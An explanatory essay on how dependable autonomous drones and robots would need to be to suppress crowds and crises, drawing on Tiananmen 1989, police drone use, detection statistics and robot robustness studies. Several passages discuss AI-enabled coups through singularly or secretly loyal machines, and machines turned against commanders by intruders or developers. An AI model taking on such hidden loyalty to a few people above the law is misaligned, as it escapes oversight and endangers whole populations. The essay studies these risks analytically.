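# How reliable autonomous security forces must be when they face crowds and unforeseen crises

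## Why rulers depend on the people who enforce their orders

An autonomous security force consists of drones, robots or police systems that carry out coercive tasks, from patrol and arrest to shooting, with software making some or all of the decisions. Governments have always had people do this work. People sometimes refuse, and that possibility has limited what rulers can do to their own populations. A ruler who replaced them with machines would escape that limit but would rely on the machines behaving as intended during a mass protest, a mutiny or a dispute over who is in command, which no one can fully rehearse. How reliable the machines would need to be is disputed.

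### A general refuses

On 18 May 1989, while students occupied Tiananmen Square, Major General Xu Qinxian's superiors at the Beijing Military Region ordered him to send about 15,000 troops into Beijing within two days to enforce martial law. Xu commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force about 90 miles from the capital. The troops were to bring ammunition, heavy machine guns and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles. According to the transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu replied that this was a mass political movement, that the leadership should settle it mainly by political means, and that the police would be enough if force was needed. He said that the lines are clear in battle, but here good people and bad people, soldiers and civilians, were mixed together, and he did not see how anyone could carry out the order. He added that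 those who had appointed him could also dismiss him.

Most of this became public only when a six-hour video of Xu's secret court-martial appeared online on 25 November 2025, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the hearing to 17 March 1990. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025) reported that the historian Wu Renhua, who joined the protests as a young scholar, checked the footage and judged it authentic, and that two other historians saw no reason to doubt it.

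Xu's refusal in the video is narrower than the legend. Under pressure, he telephoned the order to his army's political commissar but told him that he would not command the operation himself. The next day, after a fellow officer pleaded with him, he said he would stay with the army if it went in, but by then it was too late. In court he denied one of the more political remarks in the indictment, that such an order should come from the state and not from the Party. Human Rights in China also describes him refusing to sign a deployment order, which fits poorly with Wu's observation that the commanders gave their orders orally, without a written record. He certainly refused to lead the troops in. The authorities removed him on 23 May, and the court later sentenced him to five years in prison.

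Xu's refusal did not save the protest. Under a new commander, the 38th Army shot its way into Beijing on the night of 3 June, hitting bystanders as well as people who resisted. The crackdown killed hundreds of people, or thousands by some estimates. But the leadership had great difficulty getting that far. Jacobs and Buckley (2014), in *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light*, used interviews and internal army documents held at Princeton to describe the two weeks between Xu's refusal and the assault. His stand fed a fear that the army might split, and the party elders responded by mobilising between 180,000 and 250,000 troops. Someone disconnected many of the telephones that senior officials used to talk to one another. A first attempt to enter the city, on 20 May, stalled when residents surrounded the convoys. One soldier, Chen Guang, remembered three days on Chang'an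 Avenue during which students brought his unit food, walked the soldiers to the toilets and argued with them throughout. The commanders withdrew the troops, partly because they feared the soldiers' loyalties were shifting, and put them through about ten days of indoctrination before trying again.

Even a totalitarian ruler needs the cooperation of enough soldiers and police, though not all of them, and he has to spend time and money and take political risks to get it. If a government treats its security forces too badly, or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Units and individual soldiers can also decide how to carry out an order, and whether to carry it out at all.

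### Taking the people out

AI could close both channels at once. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that even dictators rely on others today, which spreads power through a society whether or not anyone intends it, and that AI systems able to control robots that fully replace soldiers would end this reliance if someone had made the systems singularly loyal. A singularly loyal system is disposed to put the orders of one person or a small group above the law and every other authority. The ruler might not even have to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

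Forethought expects pressure to build military systems that respect the law, so it does not expect this loyalty to appear by default. But it names several things that could defeat that pressure. Heads of state have formal authority over armies and a clear interest in machines that obey them. Rules for what a machine should do when laws, orders and norms conflict are hard to write, and people may be reluctant to let the machine judge such cases itself. A war scare can lead a military to deploy a badly vetted system in a hurry. The scenario is explicitly about AI far more capable than any that existed when the report came out in April 2025.

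Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that present-day autocracies can be only so repressive because they need humans to carry out their orders, and humans often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. He imagined a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and suppress dissent at home by following every citizen. His main fear was that there would be too few "fingers on the button", because a handful of people could run such an army without anyone else's cooperation. He applied the point to democracies as well. In Ross Douthat's interview *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.* (February 2026), he said that constitutional protections in the military rest on the hope that people would disobey illegal orders, and that fully autonomous weapons would not necessarily provide that protection.

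Later that month, in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei distinguished two worries about fully autonomous weapons. He was speaking hours after the US defence secretary had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, in a dispute partly over whether the military could use the company's models in such weapons. The first worry is reliability, since a weapon might shoot a civilian or its own side, or lack the judgement a human soldier would show. The second is oversight, and he asked who could say no if one person coordinated an army of 10 million drones.

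For anyone afraid of a dictator, better engineering reduces the first of these worries but makes the second worse, because a drone army that always does what its commander wants leaves nobody to refuse him. Conversely, the unpredictability that makes AI weapons dangerous to sell might also make them dangerous for a ruler to rely on. Forethought touches on this when it notes that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI systems that are obviously misaligned, meaning systems that visibly pursue something other than what their users intend. Otherwise, its coup scenarios mostly assume that the machines will work during the coup.

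That assumption is what needs examining. If the machine replaces the soldier, how dependable must it be in the situations where soldiers have wavered?

### Two answers

Arguably, an autonomous security force must be very dependable when it faces crowds and unforeseen crises, because these situations demand judgement. Orders in a crisis tend to arrive incomplete. Wu Renhua told Jacobs and Buckley that on the night of 3 June the leaders' approval of live fire was passed down the chain by word of mouth, without guidance on when to shoot or whether to aim into the air or into the crowd, and that it probably never reached some units. Those on the street have to work out the rest, such as whether a bus across the road is a barricade or has just stalled, and whether the officer waving the column back has the authority to do so. A soldier can use common sense and a feel for what his superiors would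 want, whereas software depends on whatever its training happened to produce, and few training examples can resemble an uprising in the capital. Amodei told CBS News that the AI models of February 2026 had a basic unpredictability that nobody had solved. The ruler has selfish reasons to care about this, because a machine that misjudges a crowd may shoot his supporters or his own officials, and may bring far more people onto the streets.

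The other answer is that crude force needs little judgement, and the same night in Beijing can be used to support it. The troops lacked proper crowd-control equipment, their instructions were vague, and many of them were frightened. They shot bystanders, but the army still took the square. Indiscriminate force, meaning force applied to everyone in a place or group whatever each person has done, does not require anyone to tell a ringleader from someone walking home. In May, a general's conscience and soldiers who listened to the students for three days had nearly stopped the army, and protesters could not win over a drone in the same way. On this view, a machine could judge situations much worse than a nineteen-year-old conscript and still be more useful to a ruler who does not care whom it hits. Discriminate force, which aims at particular people because of what they have done or are doing,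 would remain harder, but he might decide that he can do without it.

### What "dependable" means

The disagreement is partly about words, since "dependable" covers several properties.

Autonomy is how much a system decides without a person. A driverless taxi, which chooses its speed, its lane and when to brake, is more autonomous than cruise control, which holds a speed the driver has chosen. Weapons also vary in autonomy, and Amodei distinguished the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine from weapons that fire with no human involvement. A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each use of force beforehand.

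Reliability is how often a system does what the person commanding it wants, across the situations it actually meets. A car that often fails to start in freezing weather may be reliable in Lisbon but not in Oslo. An average can also hide failures in the situation that matters most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security force carries out 10,000 tasks, one of which is facing an uprising, and that it does what the ruler wants 99.9 per cent of the time on routine tasks but only half the time in an uprising. Its overall reliability is 99.895 per cent. If it never failed in an uprising, the figure would be 99.9 per cent. A ruler who looked only at the overall figure would hardly notice the difference, even though his hold on power depends on what the force does in an uprising.

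Obedience is the part of reliability that concerns being willing to follow orders, as distinct from being able to carry them out. A waiter who refuses to serve a table has disobeyed, whereas one who mishears the order and brings the wrong dish has just done the job badly. Xu's failure was disobedience, and his superiors had no complaint about his competence.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained and tested on and those it meets in use. A phone that learned its owner's bare face may stay locked when the owner wears a scarf and sunglasses. The phone still works as designed, but the covered face is too different from the ones it learned from. The worry is that an uprising would be an extreme shift of this kind for an autonomous security force, and that it would come when the ruler has no time to retrain the system.

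### Four ways to fail a commander

Reliability here means doing what the commander wants, and the term implies no praise. To Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, Xu was an unreliable officer. A human or mechanical unit can be unreliable in four ways. Three of them occurred during the events of 1989, and there was a scare about the fourth.

Troops can stand idle instead of enforcing an order. Xu Feng, who commanded the 116th Division, learned of the bloodshed on 3 June and kept his troops in the eastern suburbs, pretending that a radio had broken down. Twenty-five years later, Li Xiaoming, a radar operator in the division, told Jacobs and Buckley that he still remembered the frantic calls to find out where it was. A drone might stand idle because its radio really had failed, or because its developers had trained it not to fire on unarmed people.

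Soldiers can use too much force. Wang Yongli, who rode with the 38th Army, described soldiers shaking with fear and rage as people threw bricks and bottles at them. They fired first into the air and then into the crowd, by his account without an order. Software doesn't feel rage, but a system that mistook a thrown bottle for a deadly attack would respond in much the same way.

A security force can hit the wrong target. Captain Yang De'an, an officer of the People's Armed Police, wrote afterwards that it had been hard to tell foes from friends and that the target was unclear. Amodei's examples of unreliability, the dead civilian and the friendly-fire casualty, are mostly failures of this kind.

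A unit can also act against its commander. Li took a semi-automatic rifle and extra ammunition with him because he thought his division might have to fight the 38th Army, whose loyalty everyone doubted after Xu's refusal. The army documents show that no units fought one another, so the fear was groundless, but it is easy to see why it spread. A ruler who has a hundred units and loses ten is in more danger if the ten change sides than if they stand idle, because he then has to fight them, and they may be the ones guarding his residence. Machines could turn on him because an intruder had taken control of them, or because a developer had secretly made them loyal to somebody else. Forethought gives as much attention to secret loyalty as to open loyalty.

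If a ruler doesn't care who gets hurt, his machines have to avoid only two of the four failures: not acting when ordered and turning against him. People who think crude force is enough are in effect assuming this kind of ruler. On 3 June 1989, troops had orders to take Tiananmen Square "at any cost", and under such an order very little counts as too much force and hardly anyone in the street counts as the wrong target. But a ruler may have supporters in the crowd, or fear what the survivors will do the next day. He then also needs the machines to limit their force and avoid the wrong targets.

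## What a machine has to do in front of a crowd

On 28 November 2026, thousands of people marched through Tirana, the Albanian capital, to call for the prime minister's resignation. The march began peacefully, according to Cimili's (2026) Associated Press report, *Clashes erupt in Albania's capital*. Then small groups of masked people broke away and smashed ministry windows. Police used tear gas and water cannon against people throwing rocks and Molotov cocktails, and the gas spread through the area. Gazeta Shqip's *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve?* carried a photograph of a device from a crashed drone that had reportedly dropped tear gas on the protest.

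A pilot probably decided where that gas fell. Software that took over his job would have to find the people in the street, tell the dangerous ones from the rest, judge what they were about to do, and choose how much force to use. It would also have to notice when they gave up or went home, and then stop. Police forces already use machines for some of this work, mostly the early steps.

### Six tasks, and who does them now

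Finding people is the easiest task because it takes a camera or heat sensor and almost no understanding of the situation. The Intercept's *LAPD Deployed Drones to Spy on No Kings Protest* (2026) used flight records to show that Los Angeles police launched drones at least 31 times over a 31 January 2026 protest against immigration raids, and 32 times over a 28 March rally against the Trump administration. Skydio, which makes the drones, advertises sensors that can detect a person from more than 8,000 feet (about 2.4 kilometres) and identify an individual from more than 2,500 feet.

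Software increasingly flies police drones. By February 2026, according to the digital-rights group EFF, more than 1,000 American police, fire and other emergency agencies had the federal waivers they need to automate drone flights, which lets one operator run several aircraft. Skydio's chief executive has demonstrated a system in which two officers ran eight drones that automatically followed people of interest. But people still interpret the video. In Los Angeles, the pilots and officers on the ground watch the live feeds, and the commander at the scene requests the drones. Officers at a march in Manhattan in October 2025 told DroneXL (2025) that they had six or seven Skydio drones over the crowd, or possibly eight or nine.

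Before and after the 2024 Olympics, several French operators tested software that analysed security-camera footage in real time. The law limited the trial to sporting, recreational and cultural events, which excluded protests. *What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for?*, a guide from the French data-protection regulator, CNIL, lists the eight things the software could look for, including weapons, crowd movements and people lying on the ground after a fall. The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025), found the software broadly satisfactory at detecting intruders and measuring crowd density. The software's results were uncertain for crowd movements and uneven for firearms, and it did very badly at detecting people on the ground. The French Sénat considered the results too limited and patchy to justify either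 keeping the software or dropping it.

Telling a threat from a bystander takes more information. The machine must see what people are holding, remember what they did a minute ago, and recognise someone who disappears behind a group and comes out without his hood. The robots that come closest to sorting people on their own work in traffic. CP24's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, describes 15 wheeled robots in Hangzhou that move between set positions without remote control from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. They pick out e-bike riders without helmets and cars over the stop line, and issue warnings. They have no guns and cannot arrest anyone. SUPCON, the manufacturer, says they recognise violations with more than 95 per cent accuracy, although strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can affect the sensors.

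A single picture can establish that someone isn't wearing a helmet, but not whether someone holding a stick is about to break a window or has just lost the placard that was on it. Human control doesn't guarantee correct judgment either. In 2018 Israeli forces used drones to fire tear gas at protesters in Gaza, and the research project Lethal in Disguise records that the gas hit both peaceful and violent people, including children. A UN inquiry found that one drone had dropped gas on a clearly marked field hospital.

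Reading intent means predicting what someone will do from how he moves, whom he is with and what has happened so far that day. The systems in Los Angeles, Hangzhou and France don't attempt it. The Chinese company Logon Technology goes further, claiming that its spherical robot, the RT-G, can recognise criminal activity and detain suspects by itself. According to heise online's *Fighting crime*, the robot has patrolled on trial with police officers. Part of its job is recognising people already on a wanted list, which is much easier than working out what a stranger in a crowd intends.

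It is easy to program a machine with a sequence of increasing force, but hard to program it to decide when to escalate, because people who stay after an order to disperse may not have heard it or may have no open street to leave by. Police in the Indian state of Haryana demonstrated one such sequence in 2025, using drones that warn protesters over a loudspeaker, then spray indelible ink on those who stay so that officers can identify them later, and in extreme situations drop tear gas. Officers operate these drones, and The Tribune's *Smart policing in Haryana, cops adopt drones to control crowd* mentions a first group of 23 who had completed the training. Turkish police have used loudspeaker drones only to give warnings, dispersing people who were drinking in public, as Bianet's *'This is a police drone'* (2026) reported.

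In the best-known case of police killing someone with a robot, officers controlled it remotely. After a sniper shot five officers dead in Dallas in 2016, police used a robot to set off explosives that killed him. No police force had killed a suspect this way before, according to Har and Lauer (2022) in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*. The officers had already decided whom to kill and why, and the robot only carried the charge. A more ambitious product is planned for American schools. EFF reported that a company called Campus Guardian Angel would run pilot programmes there in autumn 2026 with drones that can crash into a gunman or shoot irritants at him. EFF objected that the demonstrations it had seen used stationary mannequins in controlled conditions.

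Next, the machine has to notice surrender or dispersal, which requires it to follow a situation as it changes. At the Los Angeles rally on 28 March, the drones began circling at 2 p.m., police ordered the crowd to disperse at 5.30, and the flights went on until 9. Police arrested 75 people, 74 of them only for not dispersing. From above, a protester who stayed looked much the same at six o'clock as at five, but was acting lawfully at five and was a suspect by six. A machine would have to know that police had given the order and which streets it covered, and decide whether a man walking slowly northwards was obeying it. Software measures crowd density fairly well, and falling density is a useful sign that people are leaving, but a crowd can also thin out in one street because it is regrouping in the next.

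Then the machine has to stop using force. A frightened policeman may hit someone for too long, but he gets tired, and he can usually see that the person has collapsed. SUPCON's Cao Hui recommended the traffic robot because "It doesn't get tired". An armed machine that doesn't get tired would be worrying, especially if it was as bad as the French software at recognising a person on the ground.

In these deployments, software moves the machine, finds and follows people, spots a few clearly defined violations and plays warnings, while people decide on the use of force. The Chinese authorities describe a similar division in Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang*, with robots taking over routine tasks so that officers can concentrate on "more complex law enforcement duties". Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*, quotes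 a representative of the robot's manufacturer who considers marathons a good place to start because the crowds are dense and the tasks repetitive. The 36,000 runners in Hangzhou may have been as tightly packed as a protest, but they were all going the same way and were not in conflict with the police.

Police forces keep people in charge of force partly because laws and public opinion demand it, so this division of labour does not by itself show the limits of the technology. A dictator could ignore both laws and public opinion, and could also skip most of the tasks. To use force indiscriminately, a machine has to find people, which is what current systems do best, and stop at some point. The steps between finding people and stopping matter if the dictator wants to hit some people and spare others.

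### Forty armed people in a crowd of 20,000

Dangerous people are rare in most crowds, so even very accurate software can flag more harmless people than dangerous ones. Suppose a system scans a crowd of 20,000 people, 40 of whom are armed, and flags everyone it classifies as armed. Its sensitivity is the share of armed people it flags, and its specificity is the share of unarmed people it does not flag. All figures here are illustrative.

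If both rates are 99 per cent, the system flags about 40 armed people. It also flags 1 per cent of the 19,960 unarmed people, which is about 200. Only about one flag in six is right. A somewhat worse system, with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity, does far worse in the crowd:

| | 99% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Armed people flagged | about 40 | 36 |
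| Armed people missed | fewer than 1 | 4 |
| Unarmed people flagged | about 200 | 998 |
| Flags that are right | about 1 in 6 | about 1 in 29 |

In general, if a share *p* of the crowd is armed, the share of flags that are right is

sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

Here *p* is 0.002, so mistakes about unarmed people far outweigh everything else. The Hangzhou robots largely avoid this problem because the violations they look for are common. If one rider in ten had no helmet (an invented figure) and the robot had 95 per cent sensitivity and specificity, about two in three flags would be correct. A rider flagged by mistake would receive a polite warning.

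A system with 99 per cent sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.8 per cent for half its flags in the crowd to be right. It could reach that by flagging only people who fail two independent checks. If each check had 99 per cent sensitivity and specificity, the system would wrongly flag about two people and still catch 39 of the 40 armed ones. But the checks may not be independent, because a folded umbrella that looks like a rifle in one frame will probably look like one in the next, and also to a neighbouring drone running the same software. Accuracy also tends to fall in settings unlike those in which developers measured it.

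The harm these mistakes do depends on what follows a flag. If an officer takes a closer look each time, the 200 mistakes waste some police time. But if each flag triggers a shot, the better of the two systems shoots 200 unarmed people along with the 40 armed ones, and a few of the 40 may be the ruler's own plain-clothes police. The same calculation applies to human officers, who may well be less accurate than either system. Captain Yang, for example, could not tell foes from friends in Beijing in 1989 and would probably not have reached 99 per cent accuracy.

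These numbers matter only to a ruler who wants to use force selectively, because one who has decided to fire on all 20,000 people in the crowd does not need the machine to flag individuals.

### Could a machine pass the legal tests?

International law requires discriminate force, and Human Rights Watch argues that machines cannot deliver it. Its *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) is openly a campaigning document, since the organisation co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign and wants a treaty against weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control. But its account of what the law requires of a police officer is useful because it breaks the vague demand for "judgement" into three tests, all of which a killing must pass to be lawful.

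An officer may use force only if it is necessary for a legitimate aim, so he has to assess how serious a threat is. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine can do this, because it may miss a tone of voice or a facial expression. People may also behave oddly in front of a robot. Someone who doesn't know what he is supposed to do might freeze or panic, and the robot might then classify him as a greater threat.

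The force must also be proportionate to the threat. According to Human Rights Watch, judging this requires a qualitative weighing of circumstances that nobody can program in advance or fully cover in training. Finally, deadly force has to be a last resort to protect life. Police officers are supposed to try persuasion and negotiation first, and Human Rights Watch thinks a machine is unlikely to be able to calm a standoff as a person can.

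Protests make each test harder. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, accepts that the line between a peaceful assembly and a violent one is often unclear. People can push and shove without the assembly becoming violent, and peaceful marchers may wear helmets, gas masks or hoods, or carry mock weapons to make a point. If counter-demonstrators attack a march and the marchers fight back, the officer has to work out who started it.

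The usual reply is that human police officers are a poor standard because they get frightened and angry, and machines don't. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued the same about soldiers. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until it is sure, while a soldier might shoot first. The frightened soldiers in Beijing are a good example of what he wants to avoid. Human Rights Watch concedes the point about fear and anger, but answers that machines also lack the natural human reluctance to kill, and that compassion helps restrain officers who could get away with more force.

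Both sides are right about the emotions, but a drone that feels no anger will still shoot the wrong person if it mistakes an umbrella for a rifle. The reply therefore addresses the worry about excessive force better than the worry about wrong targets. Using machines also suits the ruler in a way Human Rights Watch would never accept, because it removes both the fear that makes soldiers shoot too early and the reluctance that makes them refuse to shoot.

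Human Rights Watch is less convincing when it predicts that machines will probably never read people as well as people do. It relies largely on the weaknesses of existing products and on expert opinion, including that of Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur who first raised the alarm in 2013. AI has improved enormously since then, and holding a conversation is no longer the obstacle it was. The Hangzhou robots already give directions to the nearest car park, but calming an angry crowd is much harder.

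A machine could fail all three legal tests and still do what the ruler wants. The Human Rights Committee has stated that firing indiscriminately into an assembly is never lawful, but a ruler who orders it has stopped caring about the law. He may not even have to give the order. Human Rights Watch quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who expects that the threat of automated violence could keep people at home much as fear of the police and army does now. People only have to believe that the machines work for the threat to deter them, and the ruler finds out how reliable the machines are when a crowd gathers anyway.

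### How force can unite a mixed crowd

Even a ruler who ignores the law may have a practical reason to distinguish between people in a crowd. The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Clifford Stott, who have spent decades studying how peaceful crowds turn violent, found that the way police treat a crowd can change what kind of crowd it is.

Reicher's *The Battle of Westminster* (1996) describes how police action united a crowd at a student protest in London in November 1988. The students were marching against government plans for student loans. Most saw themselves as respectable people exercising a democratic right and had little in common with the few who had come for a confrontation. The police saw the crowd as a threat to public order and blocked Westminster Bridge to keep it away from Parliament. The students saw the cordon as an illegitimate attack on all of them. People who had arrived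 in separate groups began to think of themselves as one body facing a common opponent, and those who favoured resistance, whom the others had ignored earlier in the day, now seemed to have been right.

Stott and Reicher later interviewed British police officers about crowds. The officers knew that most people in a crowd are ordinary and peaceful, but they also believed that a violent minority could easily sway the rest. Once trouble started, they thought it safest to treat everyone as dangerous. The police have the power to act on this belief, using cordons and charges that affect everyone in the street. The crowd then becomes more united and more hostile, which the police take as proof that they were right to worry. Peaceful people also stop restraining the violent ones, because throwing a bottle has begun to look like self-defence.

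The process can work in the other direction too. At the 2004 European football championship in Portugal, police in the host cities followed advice based on this research. Officers in ordinary uniforms mixed with the fans and talked to them, while riot units stayed out of sight and intervened only against particular people who caused trouble. Stott and his colleagues found little disorder among England supporters in those cities, and saw fans restraining one another. Serious riots broke out in Albufeira, a resort policed by a different force that had not adopted the approach. The comparison fits what Reicher saw on the bridge, though a beach resort full of bars differs from a match city in ways other than policing.

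If this account is right, the 200 mistaken flags do more harm than the table shows. Each of the 200 people is surrounded by friends and strangers who can see that he was unarmed, and who learn that being peaceful won't protect them. Some of them may pick up stones. The system then faces more than 40 dangerous people, partly because of its own mistakes. A larger share of its later flags would be right, so it would look more accurate even though the ruler's position had become worse. Developers who tested the system on recordings of crowds would miss this effect, because people in a recording don't react to what the system does.

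The Portuguese approach also depended on the skills current police machines are worst at. An officer who chats with supporters for an hour learns who the troublemakers are, and the other supporters learn that he can tell the difference. A drone with a loudspeaker addresses everyone at once, troublemakers and other supporters alike.

Reicher and Stott mostly studied protests and football crowds in Western Europe, where the police used batons, horses and sometimes gas. Their findings give good reason to expect that indiscriminate treatment will unite a mixed crowd against whoever is in charge, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a united crowd would stay in the street when machines were shooting at it.

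## Why unrehearsed situations are the hardest test

A police force can test a traffic robot at one junction for a month, correct its mistakes and try again, but it cannot do this with an uprising. Software that learns from examples will have few that resemble the uprising it faces, and people in the street will do their best to make even those misleading.

### Too few uprisings to learn from

Protests are common and widely filmed. Crises in which a protest threatens the government and the security forces begin to split are much rarer, and a country can go decades without one. The records that would be most useful for training a machine, such as which orders reached which unit and who obeyed them, also tend to stay secret. The video of Xu Qinxian's court-martial, for example, took more than 35 years to become public.

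Each crisis also differs from the last. The Beijing residents who argued with soldiers posed a different problem from the masked groups in Tirana. A mutiny may begin with a general's phone call, which no street camera will pick up. A machine trained on one of these crises could easily misjudge the next.

Even a perfect record in a handful of crises would prove little. If a system fails in a share *p* of uprisings, and each test is independent and just like a real uprising, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the system fails at most 1 per cent of the time, a tester must see it pass 299 tests without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. A traffic robot might deal with 299 riders in a morning. No ruler wants even ten uprisings, and ten without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent at the same confidence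 level.

Knowing the ground gives a ruler one advantage over an invading army. Kallenborn points out in *Swords and Shields* that armies can't always foresee the climate, plants and buildings where their machines will fight, and that software able to recognise a tank on a sunny day may miss it in fog or behind a tree. In Syria, Russia's Uran-9, an uncrewed combat vehicle, struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles (2 kilometres) away, and its sensors and weapons were useless while it was moving. A ruler can film the streets of his own capital in every season for years and so prepare his machines for its buildings and light, but the people there may still act in ways the machines aren't prepared for.

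### Violence detectors on unfamiliar footage

A selective autonomous security force would need to tell a fight from an ordinary scene. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues, 2026) measured how well violence detectors work on footage from new sources. The researchers used three public collections of short videos, 6,105 clips in all, and trained small classifiers to label each clip as violent or normal. They tested each classifier on clips held back from its own collection and on the collections it had not been trained on.

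| Training collection | Accuracy on its own held-back clips | Accuracy on the other two collections |
|---|---|---|
| SCVD (city security cameras) | 99% | 63–70% |
| RWF-2000 (surveillance-style footage of real fights) | 79–83% | 66–72% |
| Real-Life Violence Situations (mixed sources) | 96–97% | 58–63% |

Guessing gets half the clips right when a collection is evenly split, and the detector that was nearly perfect on city cameras scored closer to 50 per cent than to 100 elsewhere. More varied training, using two collections instead of one, raised the best score on the remaining collection from 72 to 79 per cent for the mixed sources and from 68 to 74 per cent for the city cameras, but only from 67 to 68 per cent for the real fights.

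Part of the loss can be repaired by moving the cut-off, the score above which a detector classifies a clip as violent. One of the detectors trained on city cameras got only 63 per cent of the mixed clips right, but given one violent and one peaceful clip at random, it scored the violent one higher 84 per cent of the time. It could still rank the clips fairly well, and much of the trouble was a misplaced cut-off. A technician could move the cut-off using labelled footage from the new setting, but there is no such footage on the first night of an uprising.

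Software that looks for anything unusual, rather than violence in particular, seems to do even worse on unfamiliar footage. *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a method that was trained on one well-known collection of surveillance footage and tested on another. It beat all the competing methods, but scored only about 56 on the ranking measure just described, where 50 is chance. It did no better when the two collections were swapped. This is partly because the collections differ on what counts as unusual, since one treats a bicycle on a campus footpath as an anomaly and the other is about crimes such as robbery. In an uprising almost everything in the street is unusual, so flagging unusual events would be of little use.

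In the earlier example of 40 armed people in a crowd of 20,000, if sensitivity and specificity both saw such a drop, from 99 to 65 per cent, the system would flag 26 of the armed people and nearly 7,000 unarmed ones, and about one flag in 270 would be right. The real drop might be smaller or larger, because spotting weapons is a different task from spotting fights.

The classifiers that Coşkun and colleagues tested were also lightweight models that process 16 frames of each clip and run on cheap hardware. Larger models trained on far more video would probably lose less accuracy, but a ministry that wanted thousands of drones might well choose the cheap hardware.

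### Robots in slightly altered rooms

Some robots run on vision-language-action models, programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models are a leading attempt to build robots that can act on a new order without being reprogrammed, an ability a ruler would badly want in a crisis.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these models on simulated tasks such as picking up a can of soup, changing one kind of condition at a time. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97 per cent of the time in the original set-up, 60 per cent when the camera view changed, and 37 per cent when the robot's arm started from a different position. Another model, UniVLA, fell from 95 to 4 per cent when the camera view changed.

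Rewording the instructions seemed to affect OpenVLA-OFT much less, but Fei and colleagues found that this was because the model had never really been following them. On one group of tasks, it did about as well when they deleted the instruction. When they changed the requested item from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, its success rate dropped almost to zero because it tended to carry on with the task it had learned.

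A robot that ignores its orders and repeats what it did in training is more alarming to a commander than a clumsy one. On routine duty it looks the same as a robot that follows orders, because the orders are the same every day. The commander would find out which kind he had when he changed the order, for example from clearing a square to holding back from it.

Newer tests have found similar weaknesses. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested two models, ACT and π0.5, on 28 simulated tasks, with 200 attempts for every change they made. ACT hardly reacted to any change in the instructions, and the researchers suspect that it ignored them. π0.5 reacted too much. In its two-armed version, a paraphrase cut its success rate by 64 per cent, and a string of random words cut it by 91 per cent. But broader training does seem to improve robustness somewhat, as π0.5 had learned from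 a lot of web material and changes in the look of a scene disturbed it much less than they disturbed ACT.

*LIBERO-MOR* (November 2026) tested seven models under a range of disturbances. Two that normally succeeded 94 and 95 per cent of the time fell to 58 and 50 per cent. Blocking the robot's view did the most damage, cutting the models' success rates to about a third of normal on average. Delaying the robot's movements cut them to just under half. In a real crisis, smoke in the street could block a robot's view, and a congested radio link could delay its movements.

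These were almost all simulations, but Morgan and colleagues repeated five of their tasks on a real arm. The simulation accounted for about half of the variation in the real success rates. It was better at predicting how much each change would reduce performance compared with the undisturbed task, with an average error of 12 percentage points. Simulations of this kind are therefore more useful for finding out which changes make a robot perform worse than for estimating how often it will fail.

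The results are evidence mainly against relying on a machine that has to understand a new order in an unfamiliar place. They come from a robot arm at a table, which is very different from a police robot. A drone that only gassed whatever its heat sensor detected would not need to tell apart objects such as soup and sauce.

### How crowds change the test

The researchers in these experiments chose the changes themselves, and nobody was trying to beat the robots. Crowds do try to beat machines, often with ordinary objects. In February 2024, when police in Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on farmers marching towards Delhi, some of the farmers flew kites to tangle the drones. During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, demonstrators shone laser pointers at police officers and at cameras that they feared would recognise their faces. In San Francisco in 2023, activists discovered that they could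 stop a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, and they did this to taxis around the city.

The importance of these cases is easy to exaggerate. Even with the kites, the farmers did not reach Delhi, because the barricades on the road held. The drones in Haryana had human pilots, who could at least try to steer around a kite string if they saw it. The taxis are the most instructive example because software was driving them, and it did what its designers would have wanted in most circumstances. A car that can't identify an object on its bonnet should probably stop. The activists exploited that caution, but in December 2025 a power cut stranded many more of the city's robotaxis with no activists involved.

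Any machine needs a default action for situations it cannot classify reliably. If the default is to stop, a crowd could immobilise the machine by confusing it. A ruler could make the default force instead, but the machine would then use force in every unclear situation, including against people he wanted to spare. Better perception would make unclear situations less common, but he would still have to choose between these two failures when they occurred.

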